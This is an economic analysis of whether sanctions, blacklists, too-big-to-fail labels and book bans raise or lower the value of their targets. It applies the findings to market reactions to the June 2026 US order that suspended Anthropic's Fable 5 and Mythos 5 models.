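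These gains are relative to other firms, so a sanctioned firm can gain even while it shrinks. If its revenue falls by 10% and other firms' revenue falls by 25%, it has gained 20% relative to them. Some of the research that Albertson and colleagues review suggests how this could happen. When sanctioned firms lost access to foreign loans, they borrowed more at home, and other Russian firms then found it harder to get credit. Nigmatulina's title reflects this difference between the sanctioned firms and the country as a whole.

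The firms that the United States and the European Union chose to sanction were also large and closely linked to the Russian state, so the government might have favoured them even without sanctions. Nigmatulina compared firms that the West sanctioned at different times, which reduces this problem. But it is hard to rule out that the state was already planning to give these firms more money.

A state may be able to protect a few dozen important firms by compensating them, but it is much harder to protect thousands at once. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments restricted many more exports to Russia. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) found in *Trade Sanctions* that Russian firms that had relied on the restricted imports lost 14% of their output through 2023. These firms also sold less to the Russian government.

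### Rusal and its competitors

On Friday 6 April 2018, the US Treasury imposed full sanctions on the aluminium company Rusal, which produced about 7% of the world's aluminium, and on its controlling shareholder, Oleg Deripaska. On Monday, Rusal's shares in Hong Kong fell by 50.43%, according to the metals news service SMM. That is far more than normal daily variation, so this is one of the few interventions whose effect can be measured by studying a single company.

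Buyers rushed to replace Rusal's metal, and the price of aluminium rose by more than 6.5% over the Friday and Monday, according to Mining Journal's *Rusal drops on US sanctions*. By 19 April it was more than 30% higher than at the start of the month, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Aluminum, nickel burst higher as U.S. sanctions upend metals* (2018). Many of Rusal's competitors gained immediately. The figures for Chinese companies come from SMM's *Aluminium stocks soar on US sanctions* (2018):

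| Company | Country | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| Rusal | Russia | −50.4% on 9 April |
| Century Aluminum | United States | More than +12% after the announcement |
| Alcoa | United States | +5.4% after the announcement |
| Norsk Hydro | Norway | More than +6.6% on 9 April |
| Jiangsu Alcha | China | +12.7% in the week to 11 April |
| Yunnan Aluminium | China | +8.7% in the week to 11 April |
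| Shandong Nanshan Aluminium | China | +3.5% in the week to 11 April |

These are raw returns, not abnormal returns. Alcoa also raised its 2018 earnings forecast by $1 billion, to $3.6 billion, according to The Northern Miner's *Rusal sanctions sow market turmoil*. Rusal could not benefit from the higher price because many of its customers no longer dared to buy from it.

The prospect of state support did little to raise Rusal's share price. The Russian finance minister said short-term loans were possible but ruled out buying a stake. In late May the shares were still about 65% lower than at the beginning of the year, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT (2018).

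Rusal's importance also helped it because the sanctions hurt its foreign customers enough to give the United States a reason to soften them. BOFIT reported that US officials had shown flexibility partly because the threat to Rusal's production had driven up world aluminium prices. Deripaska promised to reduce his stake from 70% to below 50%, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in January 2019.

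### Three ways a firm could come out ahead

A firm could gain from a foreign blacklisting if its own government responds with support, customers at home switch to it, or investors take the blacklisting as proof that it is important.

State support is the best documented. Nigmatulina directly observed the subsidies, contracts and loans that sanctioned firms received, rather than inferring support from the firms' growth. The Chinese evidence is less direct. The poster by Liu and colleagues reports that state-owned companies led the increase in innovation among the blacklisted firms' competitors and suppliers. This fits with state funding, but the state-owned companies may also have started with more engineers.

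Home demand seems to benefit other firms more than the blacklisted one. An Entity List entry does not take American products off the Chinese market, so it does not give the blacklisted firm new customers. The firm instead has to buy from Chinese suppliers, which can explain why those suppliers gained value while blacklisted firms' revenue fell. A restriction on American exports to all of China, such as a ban on selling certain AI models there, would be more likely to send customers to Chinese developers.

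The idea that a blacklisting proves a firm's importance is the most similar to capability news but has the weakest evidence. Albertson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hu and colleagues, who found that US blacklistings made Chinese government subsidies more effective and argued that they sent a signal that made it easier for firms to raise money. But the effect depended on subsidies, so it can't be attributed to the signal alone. A rise in a blacklisted firm's share price wouldn't separate the signal from state support either, because investors may be expecting government help.

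Liu and colleagues distinguish blacklist entries that concern technology, such as AI and semiconductors, from those that concern politics, such as human rights in Xinjiang or territorial disputes in the South China Sea. Both kinds restrict a firm's supplies and might lead the state to help, but investors learn much about its technology only from the first kind. This difference could help test whether news about a firm's capabilities raises its share price. If it does, firms blacklisted for their technology should have higher abnormal returns than firms blacklisted for politics, after adjusting for how much each relies on American goods. With only 46 suitable companies, though, the test could detect only a large difference.

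### When a developer's own government imposes the restriction

The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 was an export control. Anthropic's own government stopped it from selling a valuable technology to foreigners, so its position was closer to that of the US suppliers that Crosignani and colleagues studied than to that of a blacklisted Chinese firm. Those suppliers lost about 2.5% of their value and had not replaced the lost customers three years later.

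The size of the suppliers' losses can't be applied directly to Anthropic. Chinese customers made up only 9.4% of the average affected supplier's customers, and the United States had blacklisted only some of them. Anthropic had to withdraw the two models from everyone, so its daily loss was probably much larger. But the government relaxed the order within three weeks, while many Entity List entries last for years. Also, when a Chinese company is added to the list, investors learn something about that company but almost nothing new about what its American supplier's products can do.

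State support, the best-documented source of gains, is unlikely to help a developer restricted by its own government. The US government, which would normally support Anthropic, was the one restricting it and had already designated it a supply-chain risk. In 2022, the United States both supported and restricted its semiconductor industry, approving subsidies under the CHIPS Act in August and limiting exports of advanced chips to China in October. But the subsidies paid for factories and research in the United States and did not depend on a company's export losses. An AI developer that expected to profit from an order against its own model would need some reason to believe its government planned to compensate it.

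Customers at home would not make up for the loss either, because a domestic order can close the developer's home market as well as its foreign ones. Its competitors, some of them abroad, then gain the customers. Investors recognised this when they bought Zhipu's shares in June 2026, a rally that *Zhipu share sale* (Dina, 2026) linked to the gap left by Fable 5. The sanctions on Rusal are the better comparison, because they also cut off a firm's sales and raised the value of its rivals. But a software company can switch AI models much faster than a car factory can replace a major aluminium supplier. A restricted developer would therefore have less leverage than Rusal had, and its customers would be less likely to persuade the government to relent.

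The restriction could still be evidence that the developer is important. That evidence could be stronger when the restriction comes from the developer's own government, which may have tested the model and knows more about it than a foreign government would. But investors have more reason to suspect a domestic government of acting out of favour or hostility towards a particular company, whereas a foreign government that wants to weaken a company has no reason to promote it. The blacklist studies cannot show which effect is larger, because none of them measures the value of the signal separately, even for Chinese firms.

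The blacklist evidence is a clearer warning that restricting one developer could eventually hurt others. US suppliers dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, and blacklisted Chinese firms replaced their American suppliers with Chinese ones. Foreign companies that lost access to one American model could likewise cut back on models from every American developer. In that case, an order against one developer would bring its American rivals some customers at first but reduce their foreign sales later.

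## Official danger labels that raised value or demand

The best evidence that an official warning can help the firm or product it names comes from banks and books. Some banks gained value when an official said the government would not let them fail, and library users borrowed some books more often after school districts banned them. The reasons for these gains help predict whether an AI developer could benefit similarly.

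### Banks too big to fail

In 1984 the US government rescued Continental Illinois, the country's seventh-largest bank. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank, Continental's shareholders lost their money and most of its directors lost their posts, so the rescue mainly protected the bank's creditors. That September the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises many US banks, told a congressional committee that the government would not currently let any of the 11 largest banks fail. The statement was a danger label in that it implied the collapse of any of these banks would do unacceptable damage, but unlike a recall or a suspension, it imposed no loss on them.

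O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, ran an event study of the Comptroller's statement, using the day the *Wall Street Journal* reported it because the newswire's summary of the hearing the day before had left the remark out. The banks that the newspaper identified gained 1.3%, according to *Estimating the extent of the ‘too big to fail’ problem* (Siegert and Willison, 2015), a review published by the Bank of England. Banks outside the group lost value. Investors were responding to the newspaper's version of the policy, which differed from what the Comptroller had intended. The gain extended to banks that the Comptroller did not regulate, as Allen, Cyree and colleagues (2018) note in *An Event Study Analysis of Too-Big-to-Fail After the Dodd-Frank Act*.

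Siegert and Willison give two reasons a promise of rescue can raise a bank's share price. Lenders who expect the government to repay them charge the bank less interest, and the bank may keep part of the saving as profit. Shareholders may also keep a reduced stake in a rescued bank instead of losing everything. The first reason probably mattered more in 1984, because the rescue of Continental had done little for its shareholders.

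Bond prices support the view that investors valued the promise of rescue and had not become more confident in how the banks were run. Morgan and Stiroh (2005), as summarised by Siegert and Willison, measured how much extra interest a bank paid on its bonds when its credit rating fell by one notch. Before the Comptroller's statement, the increase was 14.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for all banks. Afterwards it was 15 basis points for the named banks and 40 for the others. That 25-point difference saved a named bank $2.5 million a year on every $1 billion it borrowed after a one-notch downgrade. If the label had been a sign of quality, investors would have had no reason to worry less about a downgrade at a named bank than at any other bank.

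Continental's shares did not move on the day of the newspaper report, while shares of nine of the 11 banks rose. The government had already rescued Continental, so its investors learned nothing new from the statement. One day's returns on 11 banks are a small sample, but the bond evidence makes it less likely that the gain was due to chance.

Later banks seem to have paid to join the group. In *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-to-Fail*, Brewer and Jagtiani (2011) studied US bank mergers between 1991 and 2004 and estimated that buyers paid about $15.3 billion extra for mergers that took them above $100 billion in assets, a size at which investors might expect a rescue. Some of the extra may have been for other advantages of size, such as lower running costs.

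### When the label came with rules

The 1984 statement imposed no costs on the banks, so it shows only the value of the label itself. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators attached costs to a similar label. Since November 2011, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, has published a yearly list of "global systemically important banks", whose failure would disrupt the world economy. To make rescues less likely, regulators supervise these banks more closely and require them to hold extra capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses.

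Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt (2015), in *The perennial challenge to counter Too-Big-to-Fail in banking*, examined the share prices of the world's 300 largest banks, from 52 countries, on 12 dates between 2008 and 2011. They could estimate the effects of the rules and of the naming separately because officials announced rules on some dates and the public learned which banks the rules would cover on others. The rules lowered the value of the banks they covered, and being named raised it, but not by enough to offset the loss.

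The pattern of gains again suggests that investors expected governments to rescue the banks on the list. Swiss Finance Institute's *Is the New Regulation for Global Systemically Important Banks Effective* (2015), a summary of the study, reports that banks with more government ownership gained less from being on the list, probably because investors already expected governments to save them. Banks that had to hold more extra capital also gained less, because the requirement cost them more.

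*The stock market reaction to the public announcement of a supranational list* (Abreu and Gulamhussen, 2013), however, found no abnormal returns around the release of the first official list on 4 November 2011. Allen and colleagues cite two more studies with the same result for that date. This is probably because investors already knew most of the names. The *Financial Times* had published a leaked list of 24 banks two years earlier, and 19 of them appeared on the official one. In July 2011, regulators had also published the method for choosing the banks. One of the studies, by Bongini and colleagues, found that European banks gained when the method came out, whether or not they later appeared on the list, while US banks did not react.

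*Do CDS markets care about the G-SIB status?* (Bellia, Heynderickx and colleagues, 2020) tracks the prices of credit default swaps on 46 European banks from the 2009 leak to the 2017 list. These contracts insure lenders against a borrower's default and cost more when default looks more likely. In the early events, their price moved less for the named banks than for others, which may mean investors treated the named banks differently. The later lists had no consistent effect, probably because they contained little news.

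The most detailed results come from a second, European list of banks that matter to a single country's economy. *On Becoming an O-SII* (Andrieș, Nistor and colleagues, 2019) studied 54 publicly traded banks after the European Banking Authority published this list on 25 April 2016. The banks lost 1.04% on the day, but their cumulative abnormal return was +3.26% from three trading days before the announcement to three days after. Andrieș and colleagues suggest that investors reacted first to the cost of the rules and then to the greater chance of a rescue. Banks with less capital, which were more likely to need a rescue, gained more in the five days after the announcement.

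All 54 banks had the same event date, so these results are weaker evidence than the number of banks suggests. Banks in the euro area accounted for the gain. National regulators also submitted their own lists on different dates, mostly earlier, and the banks' shares fell after those announcements and did not recover within five days. In another study of the national lists, cited by Andrieș and colleagues, the banks' cumulative returns had fallen to −30% after two quarters. That loss is too large to attribute to the listing alone, but it is hard to reconcile with a lasting gain.

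Insurers had the largest reported gain. A 2015 study by Dewenter and Riddick, which Allen and colleagues cite, found that insurers that regulators named systemically important earned abnormal returns of 11.7% over eight events. But the first event was the US government's rescue of AIG in 2008, so the total includes the effect of the rescue as well as the label.

### Did the banks' gain last?

Morgan and Stiroh found that the bonds of the banks named in 1984 were still less sensitive to credit ratings in 1993–98, even though a 1991 law had made rescues less likely. The US Congress tried to end rescues with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which restricted emergency lending to individual firms. If investors had believed that rescues were over, the largest banks should have lost the value they had gained.

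Allen and colleagues looked for that reversal in the shares of 55 US banks between 2010 and 2015 and found little sign of it. When an amendment first limited emergency lending, the shares of 11 banks reacted negatively, but eight of those banks were among the smallest in the sample. Investors seem to have thought that the government would still rescue the biggest banks. But another study that Allen and colleagues cite found that the discount large banks enjoyed on one type of debt shrank by 94% after the law passed. Share and bond prices may have reacted differently because lenders bear the losses when the government refuses a rescue, so they had more reason to take the new law seriously.

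The named banks became more valuable because taxpayers carried the risk. Taxpayers got no share of that gain, and neither did smaller banks, which had to compete with rivals that could borrow more cheaply.

### Banned books

Book bans work differently, because the benefit is publicity. Most bans in the United States come from a school district or public library, which removes the book from its own shelves. The book stays on sale elsewhere, and many people may first hear of it through the ban. People often call this the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to limit views of a photograph of her house led far more people to look at it.

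*Inhibition of Publication and Its Results*, an 1877 note, reports that an English book had sold 500 copies before a prosecution and 125,000 since. The note gives no comparison with similar books, so it cannot show how many of those sales the prosecution caused.

*Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of bans on loans, using monthly data from libraries in 38 states between January 2021 and June 2022. It compared the 25 titles that districts and libraries had banned most often with 349 books on other subjects that had similar numbers of loans before the bans, and measured how much more the loans of the banned titles grew from four months before the first ban to six months after it. Before the bans, loans of the two groups had followed the same trend.

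Loans of the 25 titles rose by 12% relative to the comparison books. In states without any ban they rose by 11%, so the publicity reached readers the bans did not affect. The figures probably understate demand, because a library cannot lend more copies than it owns. The titles' Amazon sales rank also improved by 41%, which a public conversion tool translates into a rise from 90 to 360 copies a month. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do not know how the tool makes its estimate, so the number of copies is uncertain.

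The average hides large differences:

| Banned books | Change in loans after the ban |
|---|---|
| The 25 most-banned titles | +12% |
| Those by less experienced authors | About +25% |
| Those by more experienced authors | No significant change |
| Those with high visibility on Twitter | About +25% |
| Those with low visibility on Twitter | No significant change |
| The other 443 banned titles | No significant change |

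Most bans therefore did not raise demand for the book. Authors gained when they had been little known and news of the ban spread on social media. Demand did not rise for their other books or for similar books by other writers.

Some of the new readers were children, whom the bans were meant to protect. In Seattle, children borrowed the banned titles about 19% more after bans elsewhere in the country. The increase came from children who had not borrowed books about race or gender identity in the first half of 2021.

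Six months is too short to tell whether the gain lasted. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite a study of the food brand Goya, whose sales rose temporarily by 22% after its chief executive's praise of President Trump caused a political dispute. Librarians may also stop buying books they expect someone to challenge. Education Week (2023) reported that schools in districts with a book challenge in 2021–22 were 55% less likely to have acquired one of 65 books about LGBTQ characters. Those districts may have bought fewer such books before the challenges, so the bans may not have caused the difference.

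Authors whose books became better known could make up for lost library purchases with sales elsewhere, but readers in the banning districts had no such compensation. The loan data combine all the libraries in a state, so they do not show whether those readers found the books another way. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also warn that their results do not apply to a nationwide ban, which would leave curious readers with nowhere to get the books.

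### What the gains have in common

In the cases where a label helped, people could still buy the product or deal with the firm. The label also brought a benefit, either a promise of rescue or free publicity, and it told its audience something new. Where one of these conditions was missing, the gain usually disappeared:

| Case | Still available? | Benefit from the label | News to its audience? | Result |
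|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large US banks, 1984 | Yes | Expected rescue | Yes | Value up 1.3% |
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | Yes | Expected rescue | No | No change |
| First official global bank list, 2011 | Yes | Expected rescue, with costly rules | Very little | No change |
| Most-banned books by newer authors | Yes, in most places | Publicity | Yes | Loans up about 25% |
| Most-banned books by established authors | Yes, in most places | Publicity | Little | No change |
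| Drugs with a first serious warning | Yes | None | Yes | Sales down 36% |

The drug row uses the results of Higgins and colleagues. Drugs with serious new warnings stayed on sale and the warnings gave new information, but that information was unfavourable and came from an agency that doctors trust. Many readers of banned books disagree with the people who ban them, so a ban does not deter them and may even make the book more appealing. How a label affects demand therefore depends partly on whether customers share the official's judgement.

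### Would a suspended AI model meet these conditions?

The clearest difference is that the June 2026 order took Fable 5 away from every customer, so people who became curious about it could not try it. Anthropic still sold older models, but the banned authors' other books gained nothing from the bans, which suggests that curiosity about one product does not spread easily to related products. Curiosity could have turned into sales once the model returned, since the government relaxed the order within three weeks and interest in banned books lasted at least six months. A longer suspension would give customers more time to switch to a rival.

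A restriction that applies in only one place would be more like a book ban. If one country banned a model that anyone can download, people elsewhere could still use it and might hear of it for the first time. The developer would gain users but might earn little from them, because they can run the model for free.

The order also offered Anthropic nothing like a promise of rescue or the state support that helped some sanctioned firms. A government that declared an AI developer too important to lose would be closer to the 1984 case. But even bank investors feared the rules that came with the implied rescue more than they valued the rescue itself, and those rules did not stop the banks from doing business.

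The main remaining possible benefit is news about capabilities. Anthropic, like the established authors, was already well known, so it probably had less to gain than an obscure developer would.

Customers might also have rejected the government's judgement, as many readers do with book bans and as the security executives who disputed the danger of Fable 5 did. The order gave such customers no reason to avoid the model itself, but it showed that they could lose access to it without warning. Readers who buy a banned book don't face this risk because they keep their copy, but a business that builds its software on an AI model needs the developer to keep supplying it.

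## Market prices around the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

The June 2026 order is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether a safety restriction raises or lowers an AI developer's value. Anthropic had no listed shares at the time, so the evidence comes from small markets in contracts on its future value, the shares of other companies, and a forecast that its author redid after the order. Most of it suggests a small loss for Anthropic and gains for some competitors. None of the reported prices for Anthropic itself rose on the news.

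### Nineteen days offline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners that use it to defend computer systems. The main dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The accounts of the phone calls before the letter come from AI Central's *Investor and Informant* and Augment Pulse's *Anthropic got 90 minutes*.

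| Date (2026, US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon's chief executive calls the US Treasury Secretary about a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards |
| Friday 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take both models offline |
| Friday 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's export-control letter arrives, and Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
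| Friday 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| Tuesday 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it went offline, and it stayed offline for 19 days. When it came back, subscribers on most paid plans could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July. After that date, they had to buy credits to use it.

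Investors had no earlier case to guide them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called the order the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind. The research firm Gartner, quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, said that no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and that it would probably happen again.

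### Two accounts of the cause

The government cited national security as the reason for the order. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to UBS's *What tighter US frontier model rules could mean for the AI trade*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in "countries of concern" might use the models. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, blamed Anthropic for the shutdown, saying the administration had let the company choose between fixing the problem and withdrawing the model. He also said the administration wanted Fable 5 back on general release as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026).

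Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the weakness was narrow, that less capable public models could produce the same results, and that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. It still trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

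Politics may also have contributed to the order. Augment Pulse cites reporting that officials felt Anthropic had not honoured an executive order on cybersecurity that the president had signed ten days earlier. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If a political dispute contributed to the order, the order is weaker evidence that the model was powerful.

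### What one contract stands for

Most reports quoted the price of a perpetual future on Anthropic, a contract that tracks the company's value but never expires and gives its holder no ownership. A company called Ventuals ran it on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to BeInCrypto's *Ventuals Exit Costs Hyperliquid Two High-Profile AI Markets*, Ventuals quoted its contracts in company value, so a price of $1,300 meant a company worth $1.3 trillion. A one-dollar move therefore meant a $1 billion change in Anthropic's implied value.

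CoinDesk's *Anthropic's pre-IPO shares fall* (2026) reported that the contract dropped 3.7% on Saturday 13 June to about $1,627, which implied a value of $1.63 trillion for Anthropic. That was 69% more than investors' $965 billion valuation in late May. Traders would normally close such a gap by selling the contract and buying the shares, but few could buy shares in a private company. The contract's price is therefore a poor measure of Anthropic's value. Changes in the price may be more useful, because whatever inflated it on Friday was probably still inflating it on Saturday.

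The fall cut Anthropic's implied value by about $62 billion. But traders held only about $8.6 million of open positions, so those who had bet on a rise lost roughly $0.3 million in total, and those on the other side gained the same amount.

### How far the price fell

The contract had traded above $1,800 in the days after Fable 5's launch, so the size of the fall depends on when the measurement starts. If a 3.7% drop ended at $1,627, the earlier price was 1,627 / (1 − 0.037), or about $1,690. The lowest of the three starting prices in the table comes from a snapshot that the data site DefiLlama took five days before the launch.

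| Starting point | Price | Change to $1,627 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June, before the launch | $1,611 | +1.0% | Did the launch and the order together change the price? |
| High after the launch | $1,800 | −9.6% | What had a trader who bought near the peak lost? |
| Just before the news | About $1,690 | −3.7% | How did traders react to the order? |

The 3.7% figure is the better measure of the order's effect. The 9.6% figure measures a buyer's loss from all causes, including the roughly 6% the contract lost between its high and the news of the order.

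However, $1,690 is the right starting price only if nobody traded on the news early. Amazon knew about the weakness by Thursday, at least five other companies contacted officials on Thursday and Friday, and Anthropic had its phone call more than four hours before the letter. If anyone who knew sold the contract during that time, part of the earlier 6% fall was due to the order. A careful study would start its event window on Thursday afternoon.

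The price after the order was almost the same as on 4 June. The order may have cancelled whatever the launch had added. But chip shares had slumped in early June and recovered by mid-month, so the contract may have been unusually cheap on 4 June.

Ordinary trading could also explain a 3.7% fall. The contract fell 3.26% in the 24 hours before DefiLlama's snapshot, when there was no order against Anthropic and only $169,403 of trading. By the test in the first section, a one-day fall of 3.7% is statistically significant only if the contract's normal daily variation is below 1.9%, and the price in such a thin market probably varied more than that.

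The 3.7% fall is also a raw return, not adjusted for market movements. SpaceX closed about 19% up on its first day of trading, the same Friday as the order. If that success would otherwise have lifted the Anthropic contract by 2%, the abnormal return was about −5.7%. The true effect could be larger than the reported one, or zero.

Lost sales can explain very little of the $62 billion fall. Fable 5 later made up about 11% of what US businesses spent on Anthropic's models. Even with annual revenue of $93 billion, which FutureSearch expected Anthropic to reach in May 2027, 19 days of Fable 5 sales at that share would be about $0.6 billion. Some of those customers switched to Anthropic's older models and kept paying. If the fall was real, it mostly reflected fear of a longer shutdown or further orders.

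### No price for the reinstatement

Ventuals closed its markets on Monday 15 June and settled the Anthropic contract at a 24-hour average price of $1,618.90. That was slightly below Saturday's price, even though Sacks had said over the weekend that the administration hoped the model would be back soon. The contract has no price for 30 June or 1 July, so it cannot show whether the fall reversed when the government relented.

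Other exchanges offered similar contracts. Yellow's *Is The Anthropic Perp Sell-Off A Warning For Pre-IPO Crypto Bets?* reports that one on Binance fell about 9%, from about $1,700 to a low near $1,545, on 22 and 23 June. This was ten days after the shutdown, so it was probably not a reaction to the order. Coinbase launched a rival contract at $1,728 on 22 June, and it fell to about $1,628 within hours. In the same session it traded between $1,560 and $1,769, a range equal to 12% of its opening price.

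Analysts quoted by Yellow blamed the drop on SpaceX. Contracts on SpaceX had traded near $155 before its IPO, which priced the shares at $135, and traders supposedly feared the same loss on Anthropic. This explanation is not very convincing, because SpaceX's shares opened at $150, closed their first day at about $161 and reached about $192 the following Monday. Anyone who had paid $155 was therefore in profit by the end of the first day. The suspension was still in force and could have contributed, but no new decision about it came out on those two days.

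Lifting the order might not have moved prices much. The government had already let some organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and FutureSearch was by then expecting Fable 5 back around 9 July. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, only about a week earlier than that, so most of the relief would have come before the announcement.

Bets on when Anthropic would go public are another source of evidence. *Prediction-Market Pricing of the 2026 Mega-IPOs* (Armani, 2026) compared odds on two prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. On 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Polymarket traders gave Anthropic a 74% chance of being listed by the end of the year and OpenAI 53%. On Kalshi, where the bet was on a confirmed flotation, Anthropic's chance was 89%.

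OpenAI's odds on Polymarket had fallen from 71% since 2 June, and on Kalshi from 86% to 64%. Investors might have lowered them because they feared that the government would restrict other American developers, but part of the fall may predate the order, and Armani doesn't link the fall to the order. Traders had staked only about $0.47 million on Anthropic's flotation across both markets, so these odds are about as fragile as the contract prices.

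### Competitors and substitutes

Zhipu, a Chinese developer that listed in Hong Kong after the US blacklisted it, gained the most. Its shares rose as much as 48% on Monday 15 June, the first trading day after the order, and closed 33% higher. News of a stronger competitor should have lowered Zhipu's value, so investors seem to have focused mainly on the customers it could win.

Within 24 hours of the shutdown, Zhipu also announced GLM-5.2, a powerful new model that anyone could download and use in any country. Zhipu's shares moved by more than 30% on several occasions that summer, usually after important news, so the jump was probably a response to news. But the order and the new model fall in the same event window, which makes their effects hard to separate. Traders Union's *Anthropic block puts OpenAI, Google and Meta on alert* reports that JPMorgan raised its target price for Zhipu from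 HK$950 to HK$1,400, citing the company's pricing and the openness of its models.

The order may also have harmed Zhipu. AI Central reports that Chinese developers, including Zhipu, had trained their models partly on the output of Claude models, a technique called distillation. Losing Fable 5 would deprive them of the best model to copy. If investors considered this, they thought it mattered less than the new customers.

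The Miami Herald's *Anthropic ban forces investor rethink of political risk* reports that shares of the French cloud company OVH climbed to their highest level since 2023. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said the shutdown was an example of what can happen to people who rely too heavily on certain models. Investors were already buying shares in companies that might benefit from a European Union plan, launched earlier in June, to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, so the order probably strengthened an existing trend. The Miami Herald gives no one-day return that would separate the order's effect from the trend's.

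Some traders bought cryptocurrencies linked to decentralised AI, meaning networks that spread computing over many owners so that no single company can switch them off. Unhashed's *Bitcoin rebound hits macro turbulence* reports that TAO, the token of one such network, Bittensor, rose 30% in 12 hours after the announcement. The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI* reports that traders also bid up another token, NEAR. The asset manager Grayscale said the order strengthened the case for such projects, but it sells cryptocurrency investments and so benefits when people agree. Tokens like these often move by 10% or more in a day, and Hyperliquid's own token gained almost 12% on the Monday that Ventuals closed. Few businesses that lost Fable 5 could have moved their work to Bittensor, so the rise is better evidence of cryptocurrency traders' enthusiasm than of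 where Anthropic's customers went.

### Amazon, Alphabet and the wider market

Amazon and Alphabet are two of the large listed companies with stakes in Anthropic. Amazon had invested about $8 billion and promised up to $25 billion more, according to Roytburg, but the order's effect on Amazon's shares would still have been very hard to detect in an event study.

Suppose a company worth $2 trillion owned 15% of Anthropic. If Anthropic really lost $62 billion in value, the stake would lose about $9 billion, or less than 0.5% of the investor's own value. If the investor's share price normally makes unexplained moves of 1.5% a day, it would have to fall by about 3% for the drop to be statistically significant in a one-day event study. Amazon also sells competing models, so some customers who left Anthropic might have stayed with Amazon. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, thought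 that Amazon was losing the race to build the best models and would not be hurt much if the leader had a setback.

The timing makes it unusually hard to measure any effect on the share price of Amazon, whose researchers had found the weakness. Anthropic's phone call came three hours before the New York markets closed on Friday, and the formal letter came more than an hour after the close. An event window starting Monday would miss any trading on Friday afternoon, while one starting Friday would also include SpaceX's debut, which affected technology shares generally.

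Share prices across the AI industry did not react visibly. The Miami Herald's column, published six days after the order, found a direct effect only in the Hyperliquid contract. Chip shares had recovered from their slump, SpaceX was rising, and a deal to end the war with Iran had cheered investors. The bank UBS expected the order to have at most a marginal effect on the sector unless the government extended it to other models or kept it longer than investors expected. UBS said a lasting regime would be more serious because about half of AI computing goes into training new models, and developers would train fewer if every advance risked a ban.

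Other analysts worried more about the precedent. Barton Crockett of Rosenblatt Securities told the Miami Herald that security concerns could now hold up future models, and called this a risk to the whole growth of AI. Both views can be consistent with flat prices, because a small chance of a very costly policy lowers a share's value only slightly.

### A forecast before and after

FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the damage. Its author forecast Anthropic's finances before the order, redid the forecast on 18 June and updated part of it on 1 July. The author gave each value a 10% chance of falling below the low end of its range.

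| Forecast | Before the order | 18 June | 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median market value 90 days after the IPO | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | About $1.1 trillion |
| Low end of the range | $750 billion | $627 billion | About $720 billion |
| Chance of an IPO before 21 May 2027 | 88% | 78% | Not updated |
| Median IPO date | 20 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | November 2026 |
| Late end of the range for the IPO date | May 2027 | April 2028 | During 2027 |

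The top row shows an increase in Anthropic's value, which the author attributes to SpaceX rather than to the order. SpaceX sold its shares at a valuation of $1.77 trillion and soon traded above $2 trillion, a sign that investors would pay high prices for very large technology companies.

The order's effect is visible in the worst-case estimates. The low end of the valuation range fell by 16%. If SpaceX would otherwise have raised it by 4%, as it raised the median, the order reduced it by about 19%. The chance that Anthropic would not go public by May 2027 rose from 12% to 22%. The author also raised, from 10% to 22%, the probability that federal restrictions become permanent and the listing is delayed until late 2027 or later.

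A delay to the share sale was the main worry. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its serious risks in a prospectus, and the government's ability to switch off the company's main product was a new risk. The author expected the financial regulator to question that disclosure closely, and a single extra round of questions could push the sale past the end of the year.

Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, double the price of its next-best model. The price forecast included a 15% chance that no model of Fable 5's class would be on sale in May 2027, in which case Anthropic's best product would sell for $25.

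After the government lifted the controls, the low end of the valuation range recovered about three-quarters of what it had lost. The author did not expect a full recovery, because investors now knew that such an order was possible and the government was likely to demand something in return. The second prediction proved right, as Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, a dedicated staff for joint research and a share of its computing power. Investors' knowledge that such an order was possible seems to have had only a small effect, since Anthropic priced its flotation on 18 November, about four weeks before the median date in the June forecast.

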